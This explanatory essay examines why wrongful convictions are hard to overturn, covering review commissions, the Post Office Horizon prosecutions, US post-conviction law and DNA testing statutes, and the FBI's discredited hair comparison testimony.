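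Some conviction integrity units have become less active. The Registry warned in its report for 2024 that voters had just replaced the head prosecutors in Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, all of which had active units. In Chicago, Hinkel found that the unit had three lawyers by September 2025, half as many as in late 2021, and had exonerated nobody for a year. The unit also refuses to consider a case while any litigation is pending. The new prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, says her approach will make reviews more consistent. Chicago Justice Project's *The Conviction Integrity Unit Under Eileen O’Neill Burke* reports that her office is unlikely to support a claim without what it considers definitive evidence, such as DNA.

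The decline could also mean that fewer errors remain to be found. This is plausible for a single scandal, and 226 of the 248 people the Chicago unit cleared under Burke's predecessor had been convicted in cases linked to Watts. The unit's exonerations fell from 113 in 2022 to three in 2023 and one in 2024, and almost all of that drop came before Burke took office. Barry Scheck, co-founder of the Innocence Project, doubts that Chicago has run out of errors and asks whether anyone believes its police and prosecutors have improved so much that the system now runs almost perfectly.

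Recent improvements would not have corrected all the old errors. In October 2025, prosecutors in Boston cleared Raymond Gaines, who had been convicted in 1976. Prisoners also seem to be still asking for help, since the Innocence Project alone reviews about 2,000 requests a year. These requests do not show how many people are innocent, but they suggest that many claims still need investigation. One year's total is not enough to determine how much of the decline came from weaker units, fewer errors or how long cases happened to take.

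Further closures of review units will make later exoneration totals harder to interpret. Minnesota's attorney general shut a statewide review unit in 2026, as *Hope lost* (Blume, 2026) reported in July. Unicorn Riot's *Minnesota Ends Conviction Review Unit With 160 Cases Still Under Investigation* reports that the unit had received more than 1,150 applications and completed four investigations. The attorney general blamed the budget. If exonerations in Minnesota now fall, that will be weak evidence of how many innocent people are in its prisons.

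### What North Carolina's low yield can show

The North Carolina commission that Thomas and Cassell used for their estimates is a review commission, a public body that, unlike a prosecutor's unit, does not have to judge its own past work. It began operating in 2007. Its staff investigate, its commissioners hold a hearing if the evidence is strong enough, and a panel of three judges then decides whether the prisoner has proved innocence by clear and convincing evidence.

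The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 16 exonerations from the 4,296 claims received by the end of 2025, or one for every 269 claims. Its breakdown adds up to 17 people, but the rate is very low either way. This could mean that almost all the claimants are guilty, or that the commission misses most of those who are innocent. The commission has cleared about three-quarters of the innocent claimants if half of one per cent of all claimants are innocent, but only about 7 per cent of them if 5 per cent are.

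The commission's reasons for rejecting a case do not show whether the claimant is innocent. It turns down more than 60 per cent of cases because the jury had already heard the evidence, the evidence was available when the defendant pleaded guilty, the complaint was about procedure, or the evidence was not reliable enough to establish innocence. It can consider only cases with new evidence. It will therefore reject an innocent man whom a sincere witness misidentified if he has no new evidence.

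The few cases that got a DNA test or a full investigation had different results. Since 2010, work funded by federal DNA grants has helped to clear 12 people, while DNA tests have supported the conviction in 16 cases. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the 12 may have been released because of other evidence. Still, the share cleared is much higher than one in 269, and it is close to the Innocence Project's results, where an estimated 60 per cent or so of DNA tests pointed to the client's guilt. Staff choose promising cases, so the same share cannot be assumed for all 4,296 claims.

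The commission's searches are the clearest sign that looking matters. In 30 cases it found physical evidence or files that other agencies had said were lost or destroyed, sometimes after a court had formally found that the evidence was missing. Eighty per cent of its exonerations came from such cases. Most of the innocent prisoners in those cases would presumably still have their convictions if they had accepted the official answer.

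Even a full investigation may not persuade the judges. In 2020 the commissioners referred the cases of Christopher Bryant, Jermal Tolliver, Nathan Cauthen and Rayshawn Banner to a panel of judges, which denied them relief in 2022. The men then sought relief by another route, relying partly on the commission's investigation, and in September 2025 a judge threw out their convictions and dismissed the charges. The state has appealed. The North Carolina Senate voted in 2025 to abolish the commission, but it was still operating in January 2026.

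### Malkinson and Sullivan

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, has investigated claims of wrongful conviction since 1997. It can demand files from public bodies, order forensic tests and refer cases to an appeal court. It refers only about 3 per cent of applications, partly because the law requires a real possibility that the court will overturn the conviction. The cases of Andrew Malkinson and Peter Sullivan show that an official body can review a wrongful conviction and fail to recognise it.

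A jury in Manchester convicted Malkinson of rape in 2004. In 2007 forensic scientists found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. Malkinson applied to the CCRC in 2009, but it ordered no further DNA tests and turned him down in 2012. It rejected a second application in 2020, the year he left prison after 17 years. Appeal, a small legal charity, then obtained new DNA results, which matched another man in the national database. The CCRC referred the case in January 2023, and the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction that July.

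Chris Henley, a barrister whom the CCRC asked to review its handling of the case, concluded in 2024 that the commission could have helped to clear Malkinson years earlier. Malkinson's case is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors surface once the evidence exists. The evidence was available from 2007, but undoing the conviction took another 16 years and the work of a charity.

Time played a larger role in Sullivan's case. In 1987 a court in Liverpool convicted him of murdering Diane Sindall, after he had made confessions that he later withdrew. He asked the CCRC about DNA testing in 2008, but forensic experts advised that a test was unlikely to produce a profile, and the commission did not refer the case. He applied again in 2021, and scientists using newer methods obtained a profile from semen that the laboratory had kept. The profile did not match his. The Court of Appeal overturned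 his conviction in May 2025, after he had spent 38 years in custody. The newer methods cleared him, but only because the sample had survived and he had applied again.

The CCRC's chair and chief executive both resigned in 2025. The government appointed Vera Baird, a former minister and victims' commissioner, as interim chair for 18 months, and the CCRC began checking old murder and rape cases it had rejected, looking for new opportunities to test DNA. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, provisionally proposed that the CCRC should no longer have to predict what the appeal court would do. This would require Parliament to change the law.

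### The Post Office convictions

British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices after a computer system called Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. Most of the convictions date from 1999 to 2015, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a charge of theft. Each was accused separately, and many were told that nobody else had reported problems with Horizon.

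The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 a lawyer advised the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to tell courts about known faults in Horizon, its accounting software, but prisoners and former defendants did not learn of this advice for years. Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission began reviewing the convictions in 2015 but referred the first large group to the Court of Appeal only in 2020, after that judgment. The court overturned 39 of those convictions in 2021.

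By the start of 2024, courts had still overturned only about 100 convictions. A television drama that January caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Ministers accepted that the law would clear some guilty people. They did so because reviewing each case separately would have taken years, and many of those convicted were elderly or had stopped trusting the courts.

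## Why does new evidence often fail to change a verdict?

Parliament cleared most of the subpostmasters with a single law, but a convicted person with new evidence normally has to persuade a court. Before DNA tests cleared them, only a handful of the innocent people in Garrett's study had asked a court to overturn their convictions because of newly discovered evidence of innocence, and none won. Even a DNA exclusion may not be enough. Marvin Grimm, a Virginia prisoner, obtained one in 2002, but no court cleared him until 2024.

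In November 1975 a three-year-old boy disappeared from an apartment building in Richmond, and searchers found his body in the James River four days later. Grimm, who was 20, lived across the hall and had argued with the boy's father. Police picked him up after a nine-hour shift and questioned him for about nine more hours before they recorded him confessing to a sexual assault and murder. He pleaded guilty in return for a promise that prosecutors would not seek the death penalty, and received a life sentence. According to the Court of Appeals of Virginia's *Grimm v. Commonwealth* (2024), state law did not allow the death penalty for that crime.

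Most of the physical evidence came from Mary Jane Burton, the serologist whose files later made the Virginia DNA project possible. She reported that eight hairs from Grimm's car and home were consistent with the boy's, and that swabs from the boy's throat contained sperm. Later tests contradicted both findings.

### Getting access to the evidence

Marvin Grimm first asked for a DNA test in March 1989, five months before a court cleared Gary Dotson, but was refused. The Innocence Project's *Marvin Grimm, Jr* says he tried again in 1991 with a lawyer's help. The state laboratory tested the swabs in 2002 and found none of Grimm's DNA in most of them, though the result for part of one sample was inconclusive.

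No state had a law on post-conviction DNA testing when Grimm made his first request. Prisoners had to use procedures designed for other purposes, and their deadlines had often passed before the test existed. A court could also decide that a new test on an old swab did not count as a newly discovered fact.

The Supreme Court declined to fill this gap in *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009). William Osborne, convicted of kidnapping and sexual assault in Alaska, had offered to pay for a more precise DNA test than the one used at his trial. The justices held, five to four, that the Constitution gives prisoners no general right to test the state's evidence. They left the matter to state legislatures, most of which had already passed DNA testing laws. Osborne was a poor candidate to bring the case, because his trial lawyer had turned down a better test for fear it would confirm his guilt,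 and he had later confessed to the parole board.

Prisoners can still file a lawsuit arguing that a state's testing procedure is unfair. In *Gutierrez v. Saenz* (2025), the Supreme Court let a man on death row in Texas bring such a lawsuit, although the prosecutor had indicated that he would not hand over the evidence even if the man won. The Court did not order a test.

### What the DNA laws achieved

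Only Illinois and New York had DNA laws before 1999, when a US Justice Department report recommended easier access to testing. Another 40 states passed laws within five years, and every state had one by 2013. d'Este and Yuchtman used the different dates to separate the effect of the laws from that of the technology.

Suppose yearly exonerations rise from one to four in states with a new law, and from one to two in states without one. Better laboratories and other national changes should affect both groups, so we can attribute a rise of one to them. The remaining rise of two is the law's effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The researchers applied it to the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1989 to 2018, allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected every state in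 a given year.

The study covered 190 exonerated people, 104 of them Black, who had received life sentences for sexual offences, including some murders that involved rape. All were convicted before their state passed its law. The table shows the estimated change in exonerations per state per year once a law was in place.

| Prisoners | Exonerations using DNA | All exonerations |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.082 | +0.081 |
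| Other | +0.055 | +0.019 (not statistically significant) |

An extra 0.08 exonerations a year in each of 51 jurisdictions is about 61 people over 15 years, and the researchers put the total at 50 to 60. They describe this as an increase of nearly 200 per cent. The earlier rate they report for Black prisoners is 0.03, which would make the increase about 270 per cent, but any percentage is unstable when the starting number is so small.

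DNA exonerations also rose among non-Black prisoners, but their total number of exonerations hardly changed. The researchers think many of these prisoners would have been exonerated anyway, by finding a lying witness or hidden police misconduct. That usually takes a good lawyer and a receptive judge, which the researchers think Black prisoners were less likely to get, so for many of them DNA was the only realistic route to exoneration.

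Before the laws, Black prisoners in the data won exoneration at a rate about 60 per cent lower than other prisoners, and afterwards the gap almost disappeared. The laws also helped Black prisoners more in states with a worse history of racism, measured by lynchings, membership of the Confederacy and federal supervision of voting rules. There is weaker evidence that broader laws, such as those covering people who had pleaded guilty, helped more.

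The researchers also simulated what would have happened to 78 Black prisoners without the laws. All 78 were still waiting for exoneration when their states passed the laws. In the typical simulation, more than 60 per cent of them were never cleared during a life term, set at 39 years. Together, the 78 would have spent nearly 900 more years in prison.

The finding that the laws increased DNA exonerations is fairly secure. It holds when the analysis leaves out Illinois and New York, allows each state its own trend, or adjusts for the arrival of innocence organisations and conviction integrity units.

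The racial comparison is less certain. Given the margin of error, total exonerations of other prisoners could have risen by as much as 0.06 per state per year, or not at all. The difference between the two groups is also no longer statistically significant when the researchers account for innocence organisations and integrity units affecting each group differently.

The two groups were also convicted in different kinds of cases. Witnesses had misidentified 62 per cent of the Black prisoners and 24 per cent of the others. The others were about twice as likely to have been convicted mainly of a sexual offence against a child. DNA testing corrects mistaken identifications more readily than accusations of crimes that never happened, so the laws might have helped Black prisoners more even if everyone had had equally good lawyers. When the researchers adjusted for the type of case and the year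 of conviction, the gap in exoneration rates shrank from 60 to 38 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

Like most work on the subject, the study can count only people who were eventually cleared. The researchers estimate that 15,000 Black prisoners were serving life for sexual offences and that 3 per cent (450) were innocent. On that estimate, the laws freed about one in nine of the innocent prisoners. If the error rate was the 11.6 per cent that Walsh and colleagues found for older Virginia cases, 1,740 were innocent and the laws freed about one in 35 of them.

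### Filing in time

In December 2003 Grimm asked the Supreme Court of Virginia for a writ of actual innocence, an order that clears a convicted person. The judges turned him down the following May, ruling that he had filed too late. They added that he had confessed and that police had confirmed much of what he said. Virginia now gives prisoners 60 days from receiving a DNA result to file this kind of petition.

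A prisoner must also show that he could not have found the evidence earlier, which in Virginia means within 21 days of the final judgment. DNA evidence in a 1976 case easily meets this test, because scientists first described DNA profiling in 1985. The test is harder to meet when the evidence is a witness nobody interviewed, since the state can reply that a diligent lawyer would have found her. Some states also have laws that let prisoners reopen a conviction when the science behind it has changed.

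State prisoners who turn to the federal courts face further limits. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 generally gives them one year to file, from the end of their direct appeal or from the date they could have discovered the new facts. Before filing, they must take each claim through the state courts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that strong proof of innocence can excuse a missed deadline, but the prisoner still needs a separate claim that the trial violated the Constitution.

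An Arizona court sentenced Barry Jones to death for the 1994 murder of his girlfriend's four-year-old daughter, who died of an abdominal injury. His trial lawyer did not investigate properly and missed evidence, and the lawyer who handled his state post-conviction review did not raise that failure. A federal judge heard more than ten witnesses over seven days, found that the trial lawyer had been incompetent and granted a new trial.

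The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result six to three in *Shinn v. Martinez Ramirez* (2022). Under the 1996 Act, a prisoner who "has failed to develop the factual basis of a claim" in state court can rarely add evidence later. The majority held that a lawyer's negligence at the post-conviction stage counts as the prisoner's own failure, because the Constitution does not guarantee a lawyer at that stage. Federal judges therefore could not use the new evidence to decide Jones's claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that many people would face prison or execution "without any meaningful chance to vindicate their right to counsel" (Biale, 2022, *Divided court restricts prisoners’ ability to pursue claims*).

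The majority opinion stated as fact that Jones had repeatedly beaten the girl. Within about a year, prosecutors agreed that a new medical review did not support the finding that he had caused her death, as The Independent's *Arizona man on death row for 29 years is released* reports. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Arizona Man Freed From Death Row After 29 Years* describes evidence that neighbouring boys had hit her in the stomach with a metal bar a day or two before she died. Jones left prison in June 2023 after pleading guilty to second-degree murder in a deal with the state. The evidence that the Supreme Court had excluded helped to free him only after prosecutors chose to consider it.

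### Proving innocence

Innocence alone may not be a ground for relief, even for a prisoner who files on time. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), Leonel Herrera, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for killing a police officer, offered sworn statements that his dead brother had been the killer. Texas allowed 30 days to ask for a new trial on new evidence, and he was about ten years too late. The Supreme Court held that federal habeas corpus exists to correct constitutional violations, not errors of fact. It assumed, without deciding, that a "truly persuasive" demonstration of innocence would make an execution unconstitutional if the state offered no other remedy. Herrera's statements fell well short of that standard, and Texas executed him four months later.

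*Jones v. Hendrix* (2023) concerned a change in the law rather than new evidence. A federal jury had convicted Marcus Jones of having a gun as a felon. Years later, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that prosecutors must prove that such a defendant knew he was a felon. Jones said he had believed that his record had been wiped clean, and no jury had decided what he knew. But he had already used his one ordinary post-conviction challenge. The 1996 Act allows a second only for compelling new evidence of innocence or a new rule of constitutional law, and a corrected reading of a criminal statute is neither. The justices held, six to three, that he could not use habeas corpus to get around this limit.

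State courts can be more generous, because many states let them overturn a conviction for innocence alone. In Virginia, a prisoner must show that "no rational trier of fact" would find him guilty after considering the old and new evidence together. If nine juries in ten would acquit him on all the evidence, he would probably be acquitted at a new trial, but his petition fails if the tenth jury would be acting rationally. In 2020 Virginia lowered the burden of proof from "clear and convincing evidence" to "more likely than not". Judges can now be less certain, but the prisoner must still prove that every rational jury would acquit him.

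Grimm's second petition, in 2012, failed partly for this reason. DNA tests had excluded the boy as the source of six of the eight hairs, but the judges pointed out that the other two results were inconclusive and that some swabs had yielded no DNA profile. In 2017 Grimm asked the governor for a pardon and got no decision. The parole board had refused him 26 times, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, before he was paroled in 2020.

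That year Virginia also changed its innocence law. Under the old law, either Grimm's guilty plea or his earlier petition would have stopped the state's Court of Appeals from hearing a new one. The legislature removed both barriers and allowed private laboratories to do tests. In 2023 one of these laboratories excluded the boy as the source of the last two hairs. Another laboratory had already concluded that the swabs had never contained sperm. A toxicologist found that the boy had probably taken alcohol and a muscle relaxant at least 90 minutes before he died. That did not fit the confession, because police had spoken to Grimm at home about 75 minutes after the boy was last seen.

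The state's attorney general supported Grimm's third petition, and the Court of Appeals of Virginia cleared him in June 2024, 22 years after DNA testing first excluded him. The court reasoned that no physical evidence against him remained and that the confession could not support a conviction on its own.

### How many petitions succeed

Virginia's courts publish an annual count of petitions that, like Grimm's last one, rely at least partly on evidence other than DNA. The table uses the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Writs of Actual Innocence Report* (2021) and later editions by the court's executive secretary, Hade (2025) and Hade (2026).

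| Year | Petitions decided | Dismissed summarily | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25 | 21 | 1 |
| 2024 | 24 | 21 | 2 |
| 2025 | 27 | 19 | 0 |

In these three years the court granted three of 76 petitions, or 4 per cent, and dismissed four out of five without asking the attorney general for a response. Prisoners filed 24 petitions in 2020, 24 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, although the report for 2020 had predicted that many more people would apply once the pandemic ended and word of the new law spread.

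Like the North Carolina commission's results, these figures do not show how many applicants were innocent. One of the petitions that failed in 2025 came from Terence Richardson, who had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge over the killing of a police officer. *Innocence petition for one of 'Waverly Two' denied* (Copeland, 2025) reports that he did so on his lawyer's advice, to avoid the death penalty. A federal jury later acquitted him of the killing, but the acquittal did not overturn his state conviction.

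### A new theory of the crime

Prosecutors often respond to a DNA exclusion by arguing that the sample did not come from the culprit, as they did against the Bintz brothers. This can be a good argument, as it was in the case of Corey Hargrove, whom a Richmond jury convicted in 1991 of raping a stranger. According to Justice Mann's opinion in *In Re Hargrove* (2025), the victim recognised him in the street about a year after the attack, and no physical evidence linked him to the crime. One juror hesitated because she knew of misidentified people who had later been proved innocent.

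In 2024 a laboratory found a weak mixture of three people's DNA on the victim's underwear and excluded Hargrove as a source. The state replied that the DNA could have come from contamination or from men around her, such as her fiancé or her father, who lived with her and might have handled her laundry. The Supreme Court of Virginia agreed that the result meant little, partly because the victim had not said that the attacker touched the underwear directly.

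The calculation used earlier for doubtful samples supports the judges on this point. If testing would exclude a guilty man 80 per cent of the time, an exclusion lowers the odds of guilt only from 19:1 to about 15:1. Their concern about contamination is more troubling, because the police had kept the evidence for about three decades, yet the judges counted the lack of information about its storage against the prisoner. They did not settle how much the state must prove when it challenges evidence that it stored itself.

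The argument for keeping a verdict is much weaker when prosecutors change their account of the crime to fit a new DNA result. In 1993 an Illinois jury convicted Juan Rivera of raping and murdering an 11-year-old girl, based largely on a confession. In 2005 DNA testing showed that the semen in her body was not his. Prosecutors tried him again in 2009, arguing that she might have had sex with somebody else before the attack, and the jury convicted him. An appeal court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the evidence could not support it.

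A theory invented after a test can explain any result, so we should ask how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose that before the test there was a 5 per cent chance that the semen had nothing to do with the crime. The test would then exclude a guilty man about 5 per cent of the time, and an exclusion would cut odds of guilt of 19 to 1 to 0.95 to 1, or roughly even. Someone who adopts the new theory after the test and treats the exclusion as what they expected all along leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

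Prosecutors may discount new evidence without being dishonest. In experiments that the psychologist and lawyer Barbara O'Brien published in 2009, volunteers read a mock police file. Those who had to name a suspect partway through tended to interpret later evidence as pointing to that person. The bias was smaller if they also had to explain why they might be wrong. This was a laboratory task, and a prosecutor defending an old conviction faces other pressures, such as loyalty to colleagues and to a victim's family. But prosecutors also have some reason to be sceptical of claims of innocence, since many of the DNA tests that prisoners request confirm their guilt.

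### The case for finality

The law professor Paul Bator gave the best-known defence of these barriers in a 1963 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that no procedure can guarantee the truth, so a court that reviews another court's decision may also be wrong. If the possibility of error alone justified another hearing, no case could ever end. Bator therefore thought federal judges should usually ask whether the state courts had given the prisoner a full and fair hearing, instead of deciding the same questions again. He also worried that trial judges would feel less responsible for their decisions if they expected somebody else to redo them.

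Delay can make a second hearing worse than the first. Witnesses forget, move away or die, and a prosecutor with a sound case may be unable to prove it again. The victim in Hargrove's case died in 1997, so a new jury could only have heard her testimony read aloud. Weak claims also take up time judges need for strong ones. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1953 that a judge who has to search a haystack for a needle may decide the needle is not worth finding.

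The majority in *Shinn* added that a federal order to retry or release a prisoner overrides the state's power to enforce its own criminal law. The U.S. Supreme Court describes habeas corpus as a protection against "extreme malfunctions" in state courts, not a second appeal. Victims' families also have an interest in seeing the case end. In *Arizona Attorney General Mark Brnovich Gains Victory at SCOTUS*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office welcomed the ruling as a check on "endless delays" by convicted killers.

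Bator's argument is strongest when a second court would hear the same witnesses after their memories have faded. It is much weaker when the new evidence is better than anything the first court had, as a DNA test on a well-preserved sample often is. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge who shared many of Bator's concerns, proposed in 1970 that prisoners should generally get another hearing only if they could also make a plausible claim of innocence. This would have addressed Jackson's concern that good claims get lost among many weak ones, because courts would have sorted claims by their strength.

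Deadlines and diligence rules do a poor job of separating innocent prisoners from guilty ones, because an innocent prisoner with a careless lawyer can miss a deadline as easily as a guilty one. They do not always save the courts work either. Grimm's case took three innocence petitions and an unanswered pardon request, and the judges who ruled against him in 2004 already had a DNA result in his favour.

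## What happens to old verdicts when forensic science is discredited?

When scientists find a fault in a forensic method, they cast doubt on every conviction that relied on it, and there may be thousands. One such method is hair comparison, which Mary Jane Burton used in Marvin Grimm's case. American courts do not automatically reopen these convictions. Somebody has to search for the old cases and tell the people convicted, who then have to persuade a court that the faulty evidence mattered.

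### The FBI's hair comparisons

An analyst compares hairs by putting one from the crime scene under a microscope beside about 50 from the suspect and checking more than 20 features, such as how the pigment is distributed. The analyst may conclude that the suspect could have left the hair, but nobody knows how many other people could have too, because no study has reliably measured how common the features are.

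In a 1997 report, the US Justice Department's inspector general criticised 13 examiners at the FBI laboratory, including Michael Malone, whose hair testimony had helped convict Donald Gates of a murder in Washington, DC. A task force began reviewing the examiners' cases, but the inspector general later found that the department had not warned the states which death sentences might be affected. One man was executed four days after the 1997 report came out. The FBI took almost five years to identify the 64 people on death row whose cases involved the 13 examiners, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

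The task force had sent the cases of 402 defendants to independent scientists, but the inspector general could confirm only 15 cases in which prosecutors had told the defendant what the scientists found, The Charlotte Observer (2014) reported. The Washington Post found that prosecutors never told Gates about the criticism of Malone. He spent another 12 years in prison before DNA cleared him in 2009.

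After DNA cleared Gates and two other men convicted with the help of different FBI hair analysts, the bureau agreed in 2012 to a much larger review, which it carried out with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The reviewers looked for convictions from before 2000 in which an FBI analyst had linked the defendant to the crime and nobody had tested the hair's DNA. The table uses figures that Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues compiled for the National Registry of Exonerations in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (2023).

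| Stage | By March 2015 | By June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases involving hair comparison | 21,700 | 23,557 |
| Cases selected for review | about 3,000 | 3,499 |
| Cases reviewed | about 500 | 2,213 |
| Trial transcripts with hair testimony against the defendant | 268 | 484 |
| Transcripts with erroneous testimony | 257 (96%) | 450 (93%) |

The reviewers called testimony erroneous if it went further than the science allowed. Some analysts had said a hair came from the defendant and nobody else, some had made up a probability, and some had told jurors that in thousands of comparisons they had hardly ever seen two people's hair look alike. The 96 per cent is therefore the share of trials in which an analyst overstated the evidence, not the share in which the hair came from somebody else or the defendant was innocent.

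Some defendants die before the forensic evidence against them is discredited. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that analysts gave erroneous testimony against 33 people who received death sentences. By the time the errors were announced, nine of them had been executed and five had died of other causes.

The Justice Department promised to notify the others and offered free DNA testing if a court or prosecutor asked for it. In federal cases, it also promised not to argue that a prisoner had missed a deadline. But most of the testimony was in state courts, where that promise did not apply. The FBI had also trained several hundred state and local analysts, and it urged the states to check those analysts' work. Cole and colleagues believe that no more than 17 states began doing so, and by late 2023 none had published results.

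In 2016, courts threw out the first convictions as a result of the review, according to NACDL's *First Convictions Vacated as a Result of the Hair Microscopy Review Project*. From the announcement in April 2015 to July 2023, 27 people whose convictions had rested partly on hair comparison were exonerated, but that number includes cases from state and local laboratories. Cole and colleagues studied 125 exonerations involving hair comparison, going back to 1989, and FBI analysts had testified in only 19 of them. Even if all 19 were among the 450 trials with erroneous testimony, they would make up only 4 per cent of those trials. Many of the other defendants may be guilty, so this is not the share of innocent people whom the review helped.

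### Why the review missed much of the problem

The FBI looked for exaggerated wording, but cautious wording also helped convict innocent people. Cole and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the hair testimony in exoneration cases from state and local laboratories met the FBI's standard, so a review that looked only for exaggeration would have missed most of these cases. Analysts typically said only that the hairs were "similar" or "consistent", which jurors may have taken as strong evidence because it came from an expert.

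Analysts compared hairs in 166 cases in which the defendant was later exonerated, and in 117 of them, or 70 per cent, they reported a possible match. If they found a possible match for 70 per cent of innocent suspects and for every guilty one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and a match would be almost worthless as evidence. The true ratio is probably higher, because police may drop suspects whose hair does not match, which would make matches more common among innocent people who are convicted than among innocent suspects in general. In a 2002 study by two FBI scientists, DNA testing ruled out nine of 80 matches that analysts had made under the microscope. Hair comparison seems to provide some information, but much less than jurors were led to believe.

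Usually other evidence also pointed to the defendant, such as testimony from a mistaken witness. In ten of the 125 cases, though, no other evidence placed the defendant at the scene. An Oklahoma jury convicted Calvin Lee Scott of rape in 1983, after a trial that seems to have lasted one morning, and DNA cleared him 20 years later. Police had suspected him because of an anonymous phone call, and the victim could describe only her attacker's race and height. An analyst told the jury that two people's head hairs would look alike once in 4,500 comparisons, a figure with no scientific basis.

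DNA played a part in 102 of the 125 exonerations. Discrediting hair comparison removes one reason to think a prisoner guilty, but it doesn't show that he is innocent, and courts usually want more than discredited evidence to overturn a verdict.

The Marshall Project's *Old-School Hair Analysis Is Junk Science* (2023) describes the case of Gerald Murray, who is on death row in Florida for a 1990 murder. An FBI analyst testified that in eight years he had failed to tell two people's hairs apart only "once or twice". The Justice Department later wrote to the prosecutors that the testimony had exceeded the limits of science. The prosecutors replied that this did not justify a new trial, and in 2018 the state's supreme court agreed. The judges said that Murray had already had a chance to challenge the testimony, and that the FBI's findings were not strong enough to produce an acquittal. They also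 said that hair comparison had not been discredited, since the FBI still used it. However, from 2000 the FBI had used it only for preliminary screening, backed up by DNA testing.

The Supreme Court of Florida's *State of Florida v. Gerald Delane Murray* (2018) cites as precedent the court's 2017 decision against James Duckett, a former police officer sentenced to death for killing an 11-year-old girl in 1987. Malone had testified against Duckett, but the court refused to reopen the case on the basis of the hair review. In March 2026 it postponed Duckett's execution to allow DNA tests on the girl's underwear. The results were inconclusive, and WKMG ClickOrlando's *DNA must be analyzed in James Duckett murder case* (2026) reports that the court then ordered a statistical analysis of them.

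### Texas's changed-science law

Texas passed the best-known changed-science law, article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, in 2013, largely because of the case of Neal Robbins, whom a jury had convicted in 1999 of murdering his girlfriend's 17-month-old daughter. A medical examiner had testified at his trial that somebody suffocated the child, but later decided she could not tell how the child had died. In 2011 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, refused Robbins a new trial because nobody had proved the original opinion false.

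Under the new law, Robbins no longer had to prove that. A prisoner must have relevant scientific evidence that was not available at the trial, and show that the jury would probably not have convicted if it had heard that evidence. The law also provides an exception to the usual bar on repeat applications. The court granted Robbins a new trial in 2014, and Judge Cochran, in *Robbins, Neal Hampton*, agreed that his case had been "the tipping point" for passing the law. The legislature amended the law in 2015 to make clear that a change in one expert's scientific knowledge can count, as well as a change in the whole field.

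Texas Defender Service's *An Unfulfilled Promise* examines all 74 applications that prisoners filed and the court decided between September 2013 and December 2023. Texas Defender Service represents people facing the death penalty, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its counts are easy to check against one another. The court granted about 15 of the applications, based on the 20 per cent rate that Soberanes reports in *Texas Defender Service Report Reveals Flaws in State’s Junk Science Law*. The numbers of granted applications in the table are also calculated from published percentages.

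| Applicants | Applications | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentenced to death | 25 | 0 |
| Serving other sentences | 49 | 15 (31%) |
| With a lawyer | 55 | 14 (25%) |
| Without a lawyer | 19 | 1 (5%) |

The court dismissed 28 of the 74 filings on procedural grounds without deciding whether the science had changed. People on death row or without a lawyer had submitted 23 of those 28.

DNA claims made up 43 per cent of all claims raised but 73 per cent of successful ones. If each application contained one main claim, about 11 of 32 DNA applications succeeded, compared with four of the 42 others. Texas already had a law on DNA testing, so article 11.073 has helped least the people who had the fewest other legal options, such as those convicted on hair or medical evidence.

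Texas Defender Service blames judges for the lower success rate of claims that don't rely on DNA. The legal test is whether a jury would probably have acquitted, but the organisation says the court usually grants relief only if the new evidence leaves no rational basis for the conviction. DNA claims may also succeed more often because they are stronger. A DNA result can point to another culprit, while discrediting a medical opinion leaves the rest of the prosecution's case intact.

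The failure of all 25 death row applications is harder to explain. If each had had a 31 per cent chance of success, the probability that all would fail would be about one in 10,000. Death row applications may differ from others, since lawyers often file them shortly before an execution and after several earlier attempts. But 16 of the 25 ended with an order of a page or less that did not discuss the evidence. One of the prisoners, Charles Flores, took his case to the US Supreme Court. According to Texas Standard's *Texas’ top criminal court has stymied the state’s ‘junk science’ law*, a witness identified him at his trial after police had hypnotised her, and his supporters included the magicians Penn and Teller, who are experts in manipulating perception and saw signs of it in the case.

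The same court has also overruled a trial judge who was convinced by new evidence. Melissa Lucio was sentenced to death for killing her two-year-old daughter, who died of a head injury. Her lawyers argue that the girl fell down a steep staircase two days earlier. Lucio's trial judge concluded in 2024 that she was "actually innocent". In September 2026 a sharply divided Court of Criminal Appeals rejected that finding, and her lawyers said they would go to the federal courts (Vertuno (2026), in *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*).

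### Shaken baby syndrome

Scientists agree that hair comparison cannot identify a person, but they still disagree about shaken baby syndrome. In 1971 the British neurosurgeon Norman Guthkelch suggested that shaking could tear veins around a baby's brain without leaving marks on the head. Doctors came to associate shaking with a triad of findings: bleeding around the brain, bleeding at the back of the eyes and brain swelling. Many testified that the triad showed violent shaking and that the child would have collapsed at once. If so, whoever was with the child when the child collapsed was guilty. In some trials, doctors therefore provided the evidence of the crime itself, the method and the culprit.

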